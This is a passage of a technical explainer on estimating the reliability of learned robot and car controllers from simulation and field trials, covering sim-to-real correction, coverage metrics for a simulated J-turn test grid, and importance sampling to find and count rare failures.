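A larger simulation alone would have estimated the simulated success rate more precisely, but only field trials could show whether that rate applied to the boat. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* describes how to combine the two:

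estimated real success rate = average over many simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over the matched pairs.

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. For the network trained without the rate limit, the correction is −20 percentage points, because 14 of 15 runs succeeded in simulation and 11 of 15 on the water. If 10,000 further simulated runs gave a success rate of 93%, the estimate for the real boat would be 73%. However, with only 15 pairs, the correction is uncertain by at least about 20 points in either direction, and more simulated runs would not reduce that uncertainty.

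The method helps only when simulated results predict real ones. For one robot-arm controller, the correlation between paired simulated and real scores was 0.72, and adding 700 simulated objects to 60 real ones narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, on a score from 0 to 1. In another test the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulations did not narrow the interval. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used the same starting states in simulation and reality to control for randomness. This left few trials and wide intervals, so the researchers also ran 200 random starts in simulation.

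The boat's perfect scores have the same problem. By the zero-failure formula, 15 successes in 15 independent random trials are compatible with a failure probability of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. The properly trained network missed once in its 180 field runs, which would give an upper limit of about 2.6%. But that figure applies to an equal mixture of 12 conditions, with a thruster at half command in one run out of 12. A fleet with well-maintained thrusters would meet a very different mixture. The targets also formed a fixed grid, so both limits require treating them as random draws.

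The grid leaves out turning on the spot, the manoeuvre that had exposed the rate limit. No target lay more than 30 degrees to the side or closer than 3 m, although the network had trained on targets in every direction and as close as 1 m. The published results therefore do not show directly whether the improved network can make such a turn.

In the search missions, Batista and colleagues had the boat use its camera to find real bottles. The boat collected 35 of 40 by itself, and an operator steered it to the other five after they had drifted out of the search area. The controller followed its targets, but the separate program that chose the next target kept no record of bottles the camera could no longer see. None of the 14 conditions included a moving target, so none could have revealed this weakness.

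### An underwater vehicle that did worse in its test

Success rates can also differ between two sets of simulated runs. Mari, Nawaf and Drap (2025), in *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, trained a network to steer a small underwater vehicle across a rectangular area with obstacles. At each step, the network chose one of seven heading changes, from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right. Its success rate averaged about 74% during training. In a later test with 100 random arrangements of ten obstacles, the vehicle succeeded in 55%, collided in 17% and left the area in 28%.

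Mari and colleagues offer three explanations. The test arrangements may have been harder than those in training, the final network no longer changed as it had during training, and 100 episodes are a small sample. They suggest that a controller with a true success rate of around 70% could reasonably score this low in so few episodes.

The binomial distribution does not support that suggestion. A controller with a true success rate of 70% would succeed in 55 or fewer of 100 independent episodes only about once in 900 tests. At 74%, this would happen about once in 30,000 tests. The 95% Wilson interval for 55 successes runs from 45% to 64%.

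A difference between training and test conditions is a more likely explanation for the drop. Mari and colleagues describe training with "up to ten obstacles" in one passage and with ten in another. If many training episodes had fewer than ten, a test that always uses ten would be harder. They also point out that the training average includes early stages, when the network was still exploring. Including those stages cannot explain the drop, because early failures lower the training average and make the gap smaller.

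The difference in scores may also arise because the network was still being updated during training but was fixed for the test, particularly if the final network always takes its highest-ranked action and the training version sometimes took another. Running the final network on 1,000 new episodes drawn exactly as in training would separate the two explanations. A score near 74% would point to harder test conditions, and one near 55% would point to the network or how it selects actions.

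The lower figure is still well above that of the conventional planner, which succeeded in 8% of the same 100 arrangements. The researchers then tested the vehicle in a harbour in Marseille, where it avoided obstacles that existed only in a 3D model of the site. They report that its paths were broadly similar to those in simulation, but give no success count to compare with the 55%.

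## A car's J-turn: covering combinations of conditions

Batista and colleagues mostly disturbed their boat in one way at a time. A controller can cope with each disturbance separately and still fail when two occur together, so some testers choose a few values for each variable and run every combination. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) did this in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* with their controller, G-Maneuver, which turns a car round at speed. Its reported success rate was 90.11% under development conditions, but it passed only 16.9% of the 1,152 trials covering every combination of the values chosen for six variables.

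In a J-turn, a manoeuvre known from stunt driving, the car accelerates backwards, steers hard so that it spins through 180 degrees, and then drives forwards in the direction it was already moving. The researchers study it as a last resort for avoiding a collision when the car can no longer brake in time.

### How language models tuned the controller

G-Maneuver is a learned controller that follows a schedule of five phases: accelerating in reverse, steering, counter-steering, accelerating forwards and braking. Each phase has fixed commands and a condition for moving on to the next, whereas a typical reinforcement-learning controller calculates a new command at every time step. The two conditions that shape the turn most are the reverse-speed threshold, which is the speed at which the car starts to steer, and the heading threshold, which is how far it has turned when it starts to counter-steer.

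Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025) describe the tuning method in *ManeuverGPT*. One language-model agent adds detail to the request, a second proposes a schedule, and a third checks it against physical limits. The driving simulator CARLA then runs the schedule and records the final heading error, any collision and the jerkiness of the motion. The agents receive the result in words, for example that the car overshot by 12 degrees, and revise the schedule for the next trial without any change to the language model's weights.

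All these trials began from the same starting state. The sedan ended within 10 degrees of a half turn in 90.11% of its trials, and a sports coupe did so in 70.57%. Because the agents kept revising the schedule, the 90.11% appears to describe a series of schedules rather than one fixed controller. If the simulator is deterministic, as Azdam and colleagues assume when they argue that the tuning converges, any single schedule would either always succeed or always fail from that starting state. The 90.11% is therefore weak evidence of how a fixed schedule performs when conditions change.

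### From hazards to test variables

Chandra Shekar and colleagues chose what to vary by first identifying how the manoeuvre can physically go wrong. They followed the steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for tracing hazards back to unsafe control decisions. For each hazard, they asked how the car could exceed a limit, which measurement would show it, which control decision would cause it, and which conditions would make that decision more likely. They used those conditions as the test variables.

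| What can go wrong | Measurement that reveals it | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| The car turns too little or too far | Heading change | Both thresholds, starting state |
| The tyres reach their grip limit | Peak sideways acceleration | Weather and road friction |
| The spin grows out of control | Peak rotation rate | Reverse-speed threshold, steering |
| The body rolls too far | Peak roll angle | Reverse-speed threshold, road friction |

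Friction is on the list because braking and steering share the same grip. A tyre's forward force F_x and sideways force F_y must satisfy

√(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μF_z,

where μ is the friction coefficient and F_z the load on the tyre. Rain lowers μ and so leaves less force for turning the car.

This procedure includes each variable for a physical reason, which makes omissions easier to spot. Chandra Shekar and colleagues note that they left out actuator faults, powertrain limits, sensing errors and other road users.

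| Variable | Values in the grid |
|---|---|
| Weather, with road friction | clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) |
| Wait between placing the car in the scene and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s |
| Reverse-speed threshold | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s |
| Heading threshold | 75, 90, 105 degrees |
| Time of day | day, night |
| Time simulated after the manoeuvre | 0, 5, 10 s |

The researchers ran each of the 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 combinations once. They included the last two variables to check the test set-up, since neither should affect the turn, and neither did. Pass rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points between day and night, and by at most 0.5 among the three follow-on times. The grid therefore contains only 192 meaningfully different settings, each run six times, so the 1,152 trials are much weaker evidence than 1,152 independent trials would be.

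### Which trials passed

A trial had to meet two criteria, completion and recoverability. Completion required the car's heading to change by 170 to 190 degrees while the controller was active. Recoverability meant that normal driving could resume. During the last half second, the car could rotate at no more than 20 degrees per second, and its sideslip, the angle between where it points and where it is going, could not exceed 15 degrees. The cost function used in development scored only the final heading, collisions and jerkiness, so a schedule could score well while the car was still sliding.

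The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%), but in 20 of these it was still rotating or sliding at the end, which left 195 passes (16.9%). It turned too far in 271 trials and too little in 666, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees.

No trial passed when the manoeuvre began 0.5 seconds after the simulator placed the car on the road. With longer waits, 17.0 to 27.1% of trials passed. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think that the car was still settling on its suspension at 0.5 seconds. A controller that corrects its commands continuously might have compensated for this, but G-Maneuver can't adjust its commands within a phase.

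The effect of the heading threshold depended strongly on the reverse-speed threshold. With a reverse-speed threshold of 10 m/s, between 37.5% and 56.2% of trials passed at each of the three heading thresholds (75, 90 and 105 degrees). At 6 m/s, 43.8% passed with the 75-degree threshold and none with the other two. At 14 and 18 m/s, 12.5% and 2.1% passed with the 75-degree threshold, and again none with the other two.

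A tester who starts from a speed threshold of 10 m/s and a heading threshold of 75 degrees, and changes only one at a time, would miss a failure. Raising the heading threshold to 105 degrees still gives passes, and so does lowering the speed threshold to 6 m/s, but all 96 trials that combined the two changes failed.

### A looser score that ranked a failing setting best

The researchers' own test software also scored the CARLA trials in this study. It counts a run as a success if the heading change, including any rotation after the controller has finished, is within 25 degrees of a half turn and the simulator has not raised a collision flag. It counted 156 successes (13.5%), fewer than the stricter test despite its wider tolerance.

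Only 80 trials passed both the looser score and the stricter test. Of the 76 that passed only the looser score, 64 had not completed the turn while the controller was active, and 12 had completed it without settling. Of the 115 that passed only the stricter test, 73 failed the looser score because the simulator raised collision flags while resetting the scene, and 42 failed it because the heading drifted after the manoeuvre.

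The best thresholds also differed between the two scores. Thresholds of 18 m/s and 105 degrees scored highest on the looser one, at 54.2%, but none of those 96 trials completed the turn under the stricter test. The car typically turned 158 degrees under control and coasted the rest of the way. An engineer who relied on the looser score would have chosen this setting, and the similar totals of 13.5% and 16.9% would not have revealed the problem.

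### What the 16.9% depends on

Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute most of the fall from 90.11% to the change in test conditions. But two of the six variables, the speed and heading thresholds, are part of the schedule, so changing them changes the controller rather than its operating conditions. The grid in effect averages results from 12 versions of G-Maneuver, including six that never passed.

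The researchers vary the thresholds to see how well the turn tolerates an early or late switch between phases. This is useful to know because a delayed gearbox or a wrong speed reading could cause such a switch. Testing it would require thresholds close to the tuned ones, spread according to measured timing and sensor errors. Starting to steer at 18 m/s instead of 10 changes the schedule itself and doesn't represent a sensor error. A fair comparison with the 90.11% would keep the thresholds at their tuned values and vary only the physical conditions.

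The second problem is that a grid gives every value equal weight. A quarter of all trials used the 0.5-second wait, which started the manoeuvre while the suspension was still unsettled from the car being dropped onto the road. A bump or hard braking could leave a real car in a similar state, but nobody has estimated how often a real car would begin the manoeuvre that way. Without the 0.5-second trials, the pass rate rises from 16.9% to 22.6% (195 of 864). For the best pair of thresholds, it rises from 56% (54 of 96) to 75% (54 of 72). The 75% is probably somewhat optimistic, because that pair was the best of 12 in the same data, but it shows how much the pass rate depends on the design of the grid, even with the same controller and simulator.

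The pass rate was 20.1% in both clear and cloudy weather, 22.6% in rain and 4.9% in fog. Low friction can't explain this order, since rain had by far the least grip. In the fog trials, the car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s when the manoeuvre began, so either the fog setting or the initial speed could have caused the failures. The researchers say they cannot separate the two. Running fog trials from a standstill and clear-weather trials from 0.49 m/s would settle the question.

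### Two turns with a real car

The researchers used the simulated results to choose a setting for a Mini Cooper S fitted with a steering robot. Failed J-turns are dangerous, so they tested only at about 6 m/s, where the simulation predicted that the car could complete the turn without nearing its limits. In two runs in an empty car park, the car turned by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, and the second result was only 0.7 degrees inside the tolerance.

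By the zero-failure formula, two successes in two random trials are compatible with a failure probability of up to 78%. The researchers also deliberately avoided the settings where failure was predicted, so the runs could not test those predictions. The peak sideslip of 87.6 degrees agrees well with about 85 degrees in simulation, but this adds little evidence, because a car that keeps moving in a straight line while it turns through 180 degrees must at some point be sideways to its direction of travel.

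The simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was between 3.5 and 11 times the real car's, but its body rolled only about a tenth as far. In a real car, stronger sideways acceleration produces more roll, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. The peak averaged 17.0 m/s² in accepted trials, but tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.9 can provide only about 8.8 m/s² on a flat road. The simulator may therefore not have represented grip well enough to test the finding that rain made the turn no harder.

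### Measuring how much of the grid a test covers

A full grid soon requires too many simulations as variables are added, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues also designed a search that runs only part of it. They applied the search to the stored results, which let them compare its findings with the complete set. The search first tests the corners of the grid. Where two tested points on a line have different outcomes, it tests points between them until it finds where the outcome changes. It then tests some points in the middle and every neighbour of each setting that passed.

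After 631 trials, or 54.8% of the grid, the search stopped. The researchers measured its coverage in two ways. The Scenario Coverage Index records how many of each variable's values appeared in at least one trial:

index = Σ w_k × (values of variable k tested ÷ values of variable k in the grid),

where the weights w_k add up to 1. The search had used every value of every variable, so the index was 1, its maximum.

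Boundary coverage is the share of the failure boundary that the search has tested. The boundary consists of all passing points that have a failing neighbour one step away along some variable. All 195 passing trials in this grid have such a neighbour, so they are all on the boundary. The search tested 181 of them, which gives a boundary coverage of 0.928.

The two sparse groups, at 14 and 18 m/s with a heading threshold of 75 degrees, together contain 14 passes, the same number that the search missed. The search tested 36 of the 96 trials in the 14 m/s group and 32 of the 96 in the 18 m/s group, and all of them failed. Picking 36 trials at random from the 14 m/s group would miss all 12 of its passes only about once in 450 attempts. The search missed them because it concentrated on corners and on the neighbours of earlier passes.

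The index did not register this gap because it looks at one variable at a time. Four trials are enough to bring it to 1:

| Trial | Weather | Wait | Speed threshold | Heading threshold | Time of day | Follow-on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | 0.5 s | 6 m/s | 75° | day | 0 s |
| 2 | cloudy | 2.5 s | 10 m/s | 90° | night | 5 s |
| 3 | fog | 4.5 s | 14 m/s | 105° | day | 10 s |
| 4 | rain | 6.5 s | 18 m/s | 75° | night | 0 s |

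The four trials include every value at least once but leave 1,148 of the 1,152 combinations untested. In this study, the first and third trials would certainly have failed, and the fourth almost certainly would have. The tester would have learned nothing about the passing region at 6 m/s.

Boundary coverage detects such gaps, but a tester has to know the entire boundary to calculate it. The researchers knew it here because they had already run the whole grid. Boundary coverage is therefore useful for comparing search methods on an example whose boundary is already known, but not for deciding when to stop a new test campaign. The 45% saving may also not hold for other controllers. The search tests every neighbour of a passing setting, so it would have to run almost the whole grid for a controller that passes almost everywhere.

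Testing every region of the envelope once can still miss types of failure. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, with a simulated surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye. They divided the needle's possible starting positions into 5,075 cells by direction and depth. A systematic test visited every cell but found only three of the study's seven failure patterns. A genetic search, which generates new tests from earlier failures, found all seven, although each run covered only 11.72% of the cells on average. The comparison somewhat favours the search, which ran 18,412 tests in total and started with knowledge from earlier trials. Even so, one test cannot reveal every failure pattern in a cell where different starting positions fail in different ways.

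The robot's failure rate also depended heavily on how the researchers chose the tests. With the same simulator and pass criterion, it was 9.0% in the systematic test, 3.4% under random sampling of the same space, and 89% in the genetic search.

### Testing every pair of values

Combination testing is a compromise between testing single values and testing a full grid. In pairwise testing, each pair of values from two different variables appears in at least one trial. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that runs on three operating systems, with three browsers, two network types and two databases. Of the 36 combinations, 34 are valid, and nine tests are enough to cover every valid pair. Value combination coverage is the number of pairs tested divided by the number of valid pairs.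 It can also be calculated for groups of three or more values.

For the J-turn grid, the effort rises steeply with the size of the groups:

| Every trial set must contain | Number of items to cover | Fewest trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each single value | 20 | 4 |
| Each pair of values | 165 | 16 |
| Each group of three values | 718 | at least 64 |
| Each full combination | 1,152 | 1,152 |

The 16 trials would include 6 m/s with a heading threshold of 105 degrees, the combination that testing one threshold at a time would miss. But a tester could not tell from a failed trial what caused the failure. Four of the 16 would use the 0.5-second wait and fail whatever their thresholds. Most threshold pairs would appear only once, so the tester could easily mistake a workable pair for a bad one.

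The case for pairwise testing comes mainly from software. Qin and colleagues cite studies of fault reports in which tests of all pairs could detect over 70% of faults, and tests of all groups of three about 90%. In their own experiments on open-source programs, with 295,624 sets of tests, value combination coverage was a valid predictor of how many faults a set detects. Unlike these programs, which mostly work and fail when a few settings coincide, G-Maneuver mostly failed and needed several settings to be right at once. Its variables are also continuous, so no set of combinations from this grid would reveal a failure that occurs only between 10 and 14 m/s.

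Like the full grid, a pairwise test doesn't estimate how often the controller would fail in use. Wiesbrock makes this objection to combination testing in general, arguing that it selects similar numbers of common and rare cases, so its pass rate has no connection with the intended environment unless the tester adds information about how often each case occurs.

### Giving each condition a probability

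Wiesbrock adds this information with a probabilistic model of the operating envelope. The tester divides the envelope into classes, such as "rain, settled suspension, low speed", and assigns each class a probability. The tester can then draw new tests from the model. They can also reuse existing results by weighting the pass rate in each class by how often the class occurs, instead of by its share of the tests.

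The J-turn results show the effect. Suppose that the suspension is always settled, and that 88% of manoeuvres take place in clear or cloudy weather, 10% in rain and 2% in fog. Without the 0.5-second trials, the pass rates are 26.9% in clear or cloudy weather, 30.1% in rain and 6.5% in fog. The weighted pass rate is then

0.88 × 26.9% + 0.10 × 30.1% + 0.02 × 6.5% = 26.8%,

compared with 16.9% for the original grid. These weather frequencies are invented, and the calculation still averages over all 12 threshold pairs. It also works only for classes that the tester has tried, because no weight can supply a missing result.

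Estimating the probabilities is the difficult part. The average weather would be the wrong choice for an emergency manoeuvre, because cars need longer to stop on wet roads and emergencies in which braking is not enough may therefore be more common in rain. Conditions also depend on one another, and a table with a probability for every combination would soon be too large to maintain. Wiesbrock therefore specifies only how often each value occurs by itself and describes the dependencies with formulas that have few parameters. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

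The tester also has to decide how finely to divide the envelope. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. In the J-turn study, a fog class could contain both stationary and rolling starts. If the initial speed affects the result, the tester would have to split that class and run the missing trials.

An accurate average can hide a group for which the system is unacceptable. In Wiesbrock's example, a train may miss a person on the track at most once in 10⁸ cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10¹⁰ cases and people with dark skin twice in 10⁸. If both groups are equally common, the average just about meets the limit, although the rate for people with dark skin is twice what is allowed. Wiesbrock proposes testing each group separately, with the other conditions drawn as they occur for that group. A weighted J-turn result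 can hide a failure in the same way, because fog has a weight of only 2% and barely affects the average, even though the pass rate in fog is 6.5%.

### Requested conditions and valid results

Coverage also depends on whether the simulator produced the conditions that the tester requested. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a method for judging tests of self-driving software in simulators that generate traffic scenes with neural networks. It counts coverage at three stages: the conditions requested, those that occurred, and those that gave a valid result. A crash caused by a gap in the simulated road map, for example, is not evidence against the driving software.

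One experiment called for 360 runs with two driving programs and six scene descriptions, such as a rainy dusk or a lane closed for construction. Only 304 runs were complete, so counting all 360 would have overstated the coverage. Most of the incomplete runs were among the longer ones.

In another, they selected 100 events from a pool of 1,219 produced by a traffic simulator. Selecting only for coverage gave 58 invalid events and 17 valid failures. Their method gave 99 valid failures and no invalid events, with slightly lower coverage (0.229 instead of 0.243). It penalises events that are likely to be invalid, so its success depends on recognising them. In a check of 141 events, the labels identified all simulator artefacts correctly, but exact agreement across all categories was only 41%, mainly because of disagreements about which failures were duplicates.

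The J-turn study had both kinds of problem. Its fog trials had the requested weather but an unintended initial speed, and 73 of the trials that failed under the looser score did so only because of collision flags from the scene reset. Chandra Shekar and colleagues found these errors by examining individual results. The errors did not affect the coverage index, which was 1.

Cui and colleagues also propose that testers may end a test campaign when recent runs have added little coverage and few new types of failure, the confidence interval for the failure probability is narrow enough, few results are invalid, and no required condition is missing. This rule is more informative than a fixed number of runs, but finding few new types of failure in recent runs is weak evidence that no others exist.

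## A simulated humanoid and a simulated car: failures too rare for random sampling

The J-turn controller failed most of its trials, so its testers had many failures to study. A well-trained controller may fail so rarely that testers see no failures, and then they cannot tell whether it is safe or the test was too short. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated this problem with controllers for a simulated humanoid and a simulated car. They also developed a method that finds rare failures in far fewer runs than random sampling and still estimates how often they occur.

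### One fall in 110,000 episodes

In the first task, the controller moves the joints of a simulated human body and earns reward for staying upright. Each episode starts from a standing pose, with joint positions drawn from a fixed distribution. The controller fails if the head drops below a set height.

In the second task, the controller drives a car in the racing simulator TORCS and earns reward for moving forward without crashing. A program generates a new track for each episode, so the starting condition is the shape of the track. Any collision with a wall counts as a failure.

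The test conditions in both tasks come from the same distribution as the training conditions, so any failures are not due to the test being harder than the training.

The median humanoid controller fell once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Suppose that a team tests this controller for 300,000 episodes, at least as many as it trained for. The chance of seeing no fall at all is

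(1 − 1/110,000)^300,000 ≈ e^(−2.73) ≈ 6.5%.

Shorter tests are much more likely to miss the problem:

| Random test episodes | Expected falls | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 99.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 91.3% |
| 110,000 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 300,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

If a controller has no falls in a test of 1,000 episodes, the upper limit on its fall rate is 0.3%, which is about 330 times the true rate here. A controller that never falls would get the same limit.

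Whether one fall in 110,000 matters depends on how the machine is used. A single robot that stands up 100 times a day would fall about once in three years, while a fleet of 1,000 would average almost one fall a day.

### Learning from weaker controllers

Searching for bad starting conditions, instead of waiting for them to turn up, is also hard when failures are rare. Most search methods work by improving on earlier attempts, and they have nothing to improve on if the controller succeeds every time. Uesato and colleagues solved this by using failures from earlier in training, when the controller was still weak and fell often. The method has four steps.

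1. **Collect earlier outcomes.** Training already produces a large number of episodes, each with a starting condition and a result. The researchers can reuse these records without running new simulations.
2. **Train a failure predictor.** A second neural network learns to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition. It also receives information about the controller, such as how far training had progressed, so it can learn which starts remain difficult as the controller improves.
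3. **Search for failures.** The researchers draw many starting conditions from the original test distribution, score them with the predictor, and simulate the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeat this until the controller fails. Scoring a start takes far less computation than simulating an episode.
4. **Estimate the failure probability.** They draw risky starts more often than the test distribution would, simulate them, and reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

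The search in step 3 can show that a failure exists, but estimating the failure rate requires step 4. If a team finds a fall after 33 targeted episodes, the rate is not one in 33, because the team chose the worst starts it could find.

### Reweighting the results

As before, p is the density of the test distribution. The tester actually draws from another density, q, which statisticians call the proposal distribution. For the i-th of n episodes, let c_i be 1 if the controller fails and 0 if it succeeds. The importance-sampling estimate is

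estimated failure probability = (1/n) Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] · c_i.

If the tester draws a start 50 times as often as it would normally occur, each failure from it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true failure probability. This holds for any proposal that gives every failing start some chance of being drawn, even if the predictor behind it is poor.

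A poor predictor does make the estimate less precise. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · [∫ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) dx − P²],

where f(x) is the chance of failure from start x and P is the overall failure probability. Only the integral depends on q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is smallest when

q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x).

The square root matters when the same start sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds. A start that fails one time in 100 should be sampled a tenth as often as one that always fails, whereas a proposal proportional to f would sample it a hundredth as often. Sampling such starts too rarely gives each of their failures a large weight, so a single chance failure can distort the estimate. If every start either always fails or never does, f is 0 or 1 and the square root makes no difference.

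The tester doesn't know f, so uses the predictor's output instead. A tester who distrusts the predictor can use an exponent below one half, which moves the proposal closer to the original distribution. An exponent of zero gives ordinary random testing.

Consider an invented controller with two kinds of starting pose:

| | Ordinary poses | Awkward poses |
|---|---|---|
| Share under the test distribution (p) | 99% | 1% |
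| Chance of a fall (f) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| p · √f | 0.00099 | 0.00100 |
| Share in the best proposal (q), rounded | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of one fall (p/q) | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The true failure probability is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. In 10,000 random episodes, the tester expects one fall and has a 36% chance of seeing none. With the proposal, about 5,000 episodes start from awkward poses and produce about 50 falls. If no ordinary pose leads to a fall, the estimate is

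50 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0001,

which is again 1 in 10,000. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 20% of the true value. Random testing would need about 256,000 episodes to be as precise.

### How many episodes the method saved

Uesato and colleagues compared the method with random testing on both tasks. The first two rows give medians over the controllers they tested, and the last two give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three.

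| Episodes needed | Humanoid | Car |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| To find a failure, guided search | 33 | 5 |
| To estimate the rate, random testing | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| To estimate the rate, importance sampling | 15,000 | 750 |

The shortest guided search for the humanoid took 19 episodes. In the median case, guided search was about 3,300 times as fast as random testing for the humanoid and 200 times as fast for the car. The researchers estimated that it cut computing time from days to minutes or hours.

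The reduction is much smaller for estimating the failure rate, about 34-fold for the humanoid and 15-fold for the car. A search can stop at the first failure, so the predictor only has to identify one bad region. An estimate has to account for all of them, including common starts with moderate risk.

An estimate that is off by a factor of three can still distinguish a controller that fails once in 1,000 episodes from one that fails once in 100,000. Random testing often cannot. In a comparison of 50 controllers, it could not rank 36 of them, because all controllers without an observed failure have the same estimated failure rate of zero. For example, if one controller fails once in 2,000 episodes and another once in 100,000, there is a 60% chance that both complete 1,000 episodes without a failure. A team that then chose between them on average reward or speed could easily pick the one that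 fails 50 times as often.

The published episode counts leave out the data used to train the predictor. This is fair if the team trained the controller itself and kept the records. A buyer who receives only the finished controller has no weaker versions to train a predictor on, and would have to create some, for instance by adding random errors to the controller's commands. The buyer would then need to check whether the disturbed controller fails from the same starting conditions as the original.

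### When the predictor misses a failure region

The method assumes that the final controller fails in situations similar to those where its weaker predecessors failed. This is plausible for a humanoid, since any controller struggles with a pose that is far off balance. But training can introduce new failures. A controller might learn a quick step that prevents most falls but trips it in a few poses that an earlier, slower version handled well. The predictor would have no examples of these falls.

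Uesato and colleagues answer this objection with their results. Using predictors trained on weaker controllers, they found failures of the final controllers within a few dozen episodes, so the two sets of failures overlap, at least in these two tasks. The overlap may not be complete, because a search can find one kind of failure quickly and miss others.

A missed region is more serious for the estimate than for the search, because it can make the failure rate look too low. Uesato and colleagues' estimator is unbiased as long as every failing start has some chance of being drawn. This means that its estimates average out to the true failure rate over many repeated tests, but a team usually runs only one.

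In the example above, suppose that one pose in 10,000 always leads to a fall, but the predictor wrongly classifies these poses as ordinary. These poses double the true failure probability to about 2 in 10,000. In 10,000 episodes with the half-and-half proposal, the tester draws such a pose 0.5 times on average. The chance of drawing none is 60%, and the estimate is then about 1 in 10,000, half the true value. If the tester draws one, its weight of 1.98 triples the estimate to about 3 in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average, but the most likely result is too low, and the tester cannot tell this from the data.

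The risk grows with the tester's confidence in the predictor. If only 1% of the episodes started from poses that the predictor rates as ordinary, the chance of missing the bad ones among them would rise from 60% to 99%. The observed results would also vary less, so the wrong estimate would look more precise.

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the same problem for methods that adjust the proposal step by step as failures come in. It uses a two-dimensional test case with three failure regions. As failures become rarer, the adjustment can easily miss the third region, which biases the estimated probability. The error can be seen here because 100 million random samples provide the correct answer. That check is rarely practical for a controller whose episodes take seconds to simulate.

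### Keeping part of the test random

A simple safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the episodes from the original test distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use such a mixture, called defensive importance sampling:

q(x) = α · s(x) + (1 − α) · p(x),

where s is a distribution concentrated on suspected failures and α is the share of episodes drawn from it. Because q is never smaller than (1 − α) · p, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α at one half, the largest possible weight is 2. A campaign of 10,000 episodes is then at least as likely to hit an overlooked region as a random test of 5,000 episodes.

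Dietrich and colleagues wanted to check sets of starting conditions that were safe according to a simplified model. In one example, a car follows another and must brake without hitting it. In the simplified model, the car could brake at 8 m/s², but in the more cautious simulation it could brake at only 3 m/s². Some of the supposedly safe combinations of distance and speed therefore led to a collision.

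The researchers located these failures without using weaker controllers. They fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian process to simulated runs to estimate the boundary between safe and failing starting conditions. They chose most new runs close to that boundary, where the model's predictions were least certain, and picked the rest at random so that the search would not settle on one area too early. They then drew a shape around the predicted failures.

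Weighted results no longer follow a binomial distribution, so the usual confidence limits do not apply. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement that holds for any number of runs. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)) · 1/(1 − α),

where Z is the importance-sampling estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results and N is the number of runs. If s matches the failures well, V is small, and the limit approaches the true value roughly in proportion to 1/N. The ordinary binomial limit approaches it in proportion to 1/√N. In the braking example, the researchers observed rates close to both predictions.

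Because of the last term, this limit requires many runs when failures are very rare. At 95% confidence and with α at one half, the limit is about 17.2/N even if no run fails, compared with about 3/N for random testing. Showing that a humanoid falls less than once in 110,000 episodes would therefore take about 1.9 million weighted runs without a fall, compared with about 330,000 random ones. If failures are more common and s matches them perfectly, the weighted limit becomes tighter than the binomial one after somewhat more than 10,000 runs at a failure probability of 1%, and after almost a million at 0.01%.

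The 15,000 episodes that Uesato and colleagues needed for the humanoid therefore gave a good estimate of the failure rate, which is a much weaker result than a guaranteed upper limit. An estimate is enough to choose between two controllers or decide whether to continue training. A team that has to guarantee a very low failure rate may still be better off with a long random test, which does not depend on a predictor.

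### From finding failures to training on them

Recent work also uses failure predictors to choose training data. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that random training conditions produce fewer failures as a controller improves, so it learns less from further practice. One of their controllers, for a simulated four-legged robot, failed about once in every 2,800 runs.

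Their predictor learns from the current controller's successes and failures. It scores a list of candidate conditions, such as 10,000 patches of terrain for the walking robot or 1,331 possible pushes for a robot arm. The researchers draw most training conditions in proportion to a function of this score and reserve a small share ε for uniform draws, so every candidate can still be selected. If all candidates are equally likely under the original distribution, no draw can have a weight above 1/ε. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) combines a learned proposal with the same kind of safeguard to test language models.

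He and colleagues stress that the score only ranks conditions by risk and is not a calibrated probability. For the walking robot, they discarded many of the safe moments before training the predictor, which would raise the predicted risk throughout. This distortion does not bias the importance-sampling estimate, because the weights depend only on the known probabilities p and q, but it may leave the square root of the score far from the best proposal. A tester also cannot take a score of 0.3 to mean that three runs in ten will fail.

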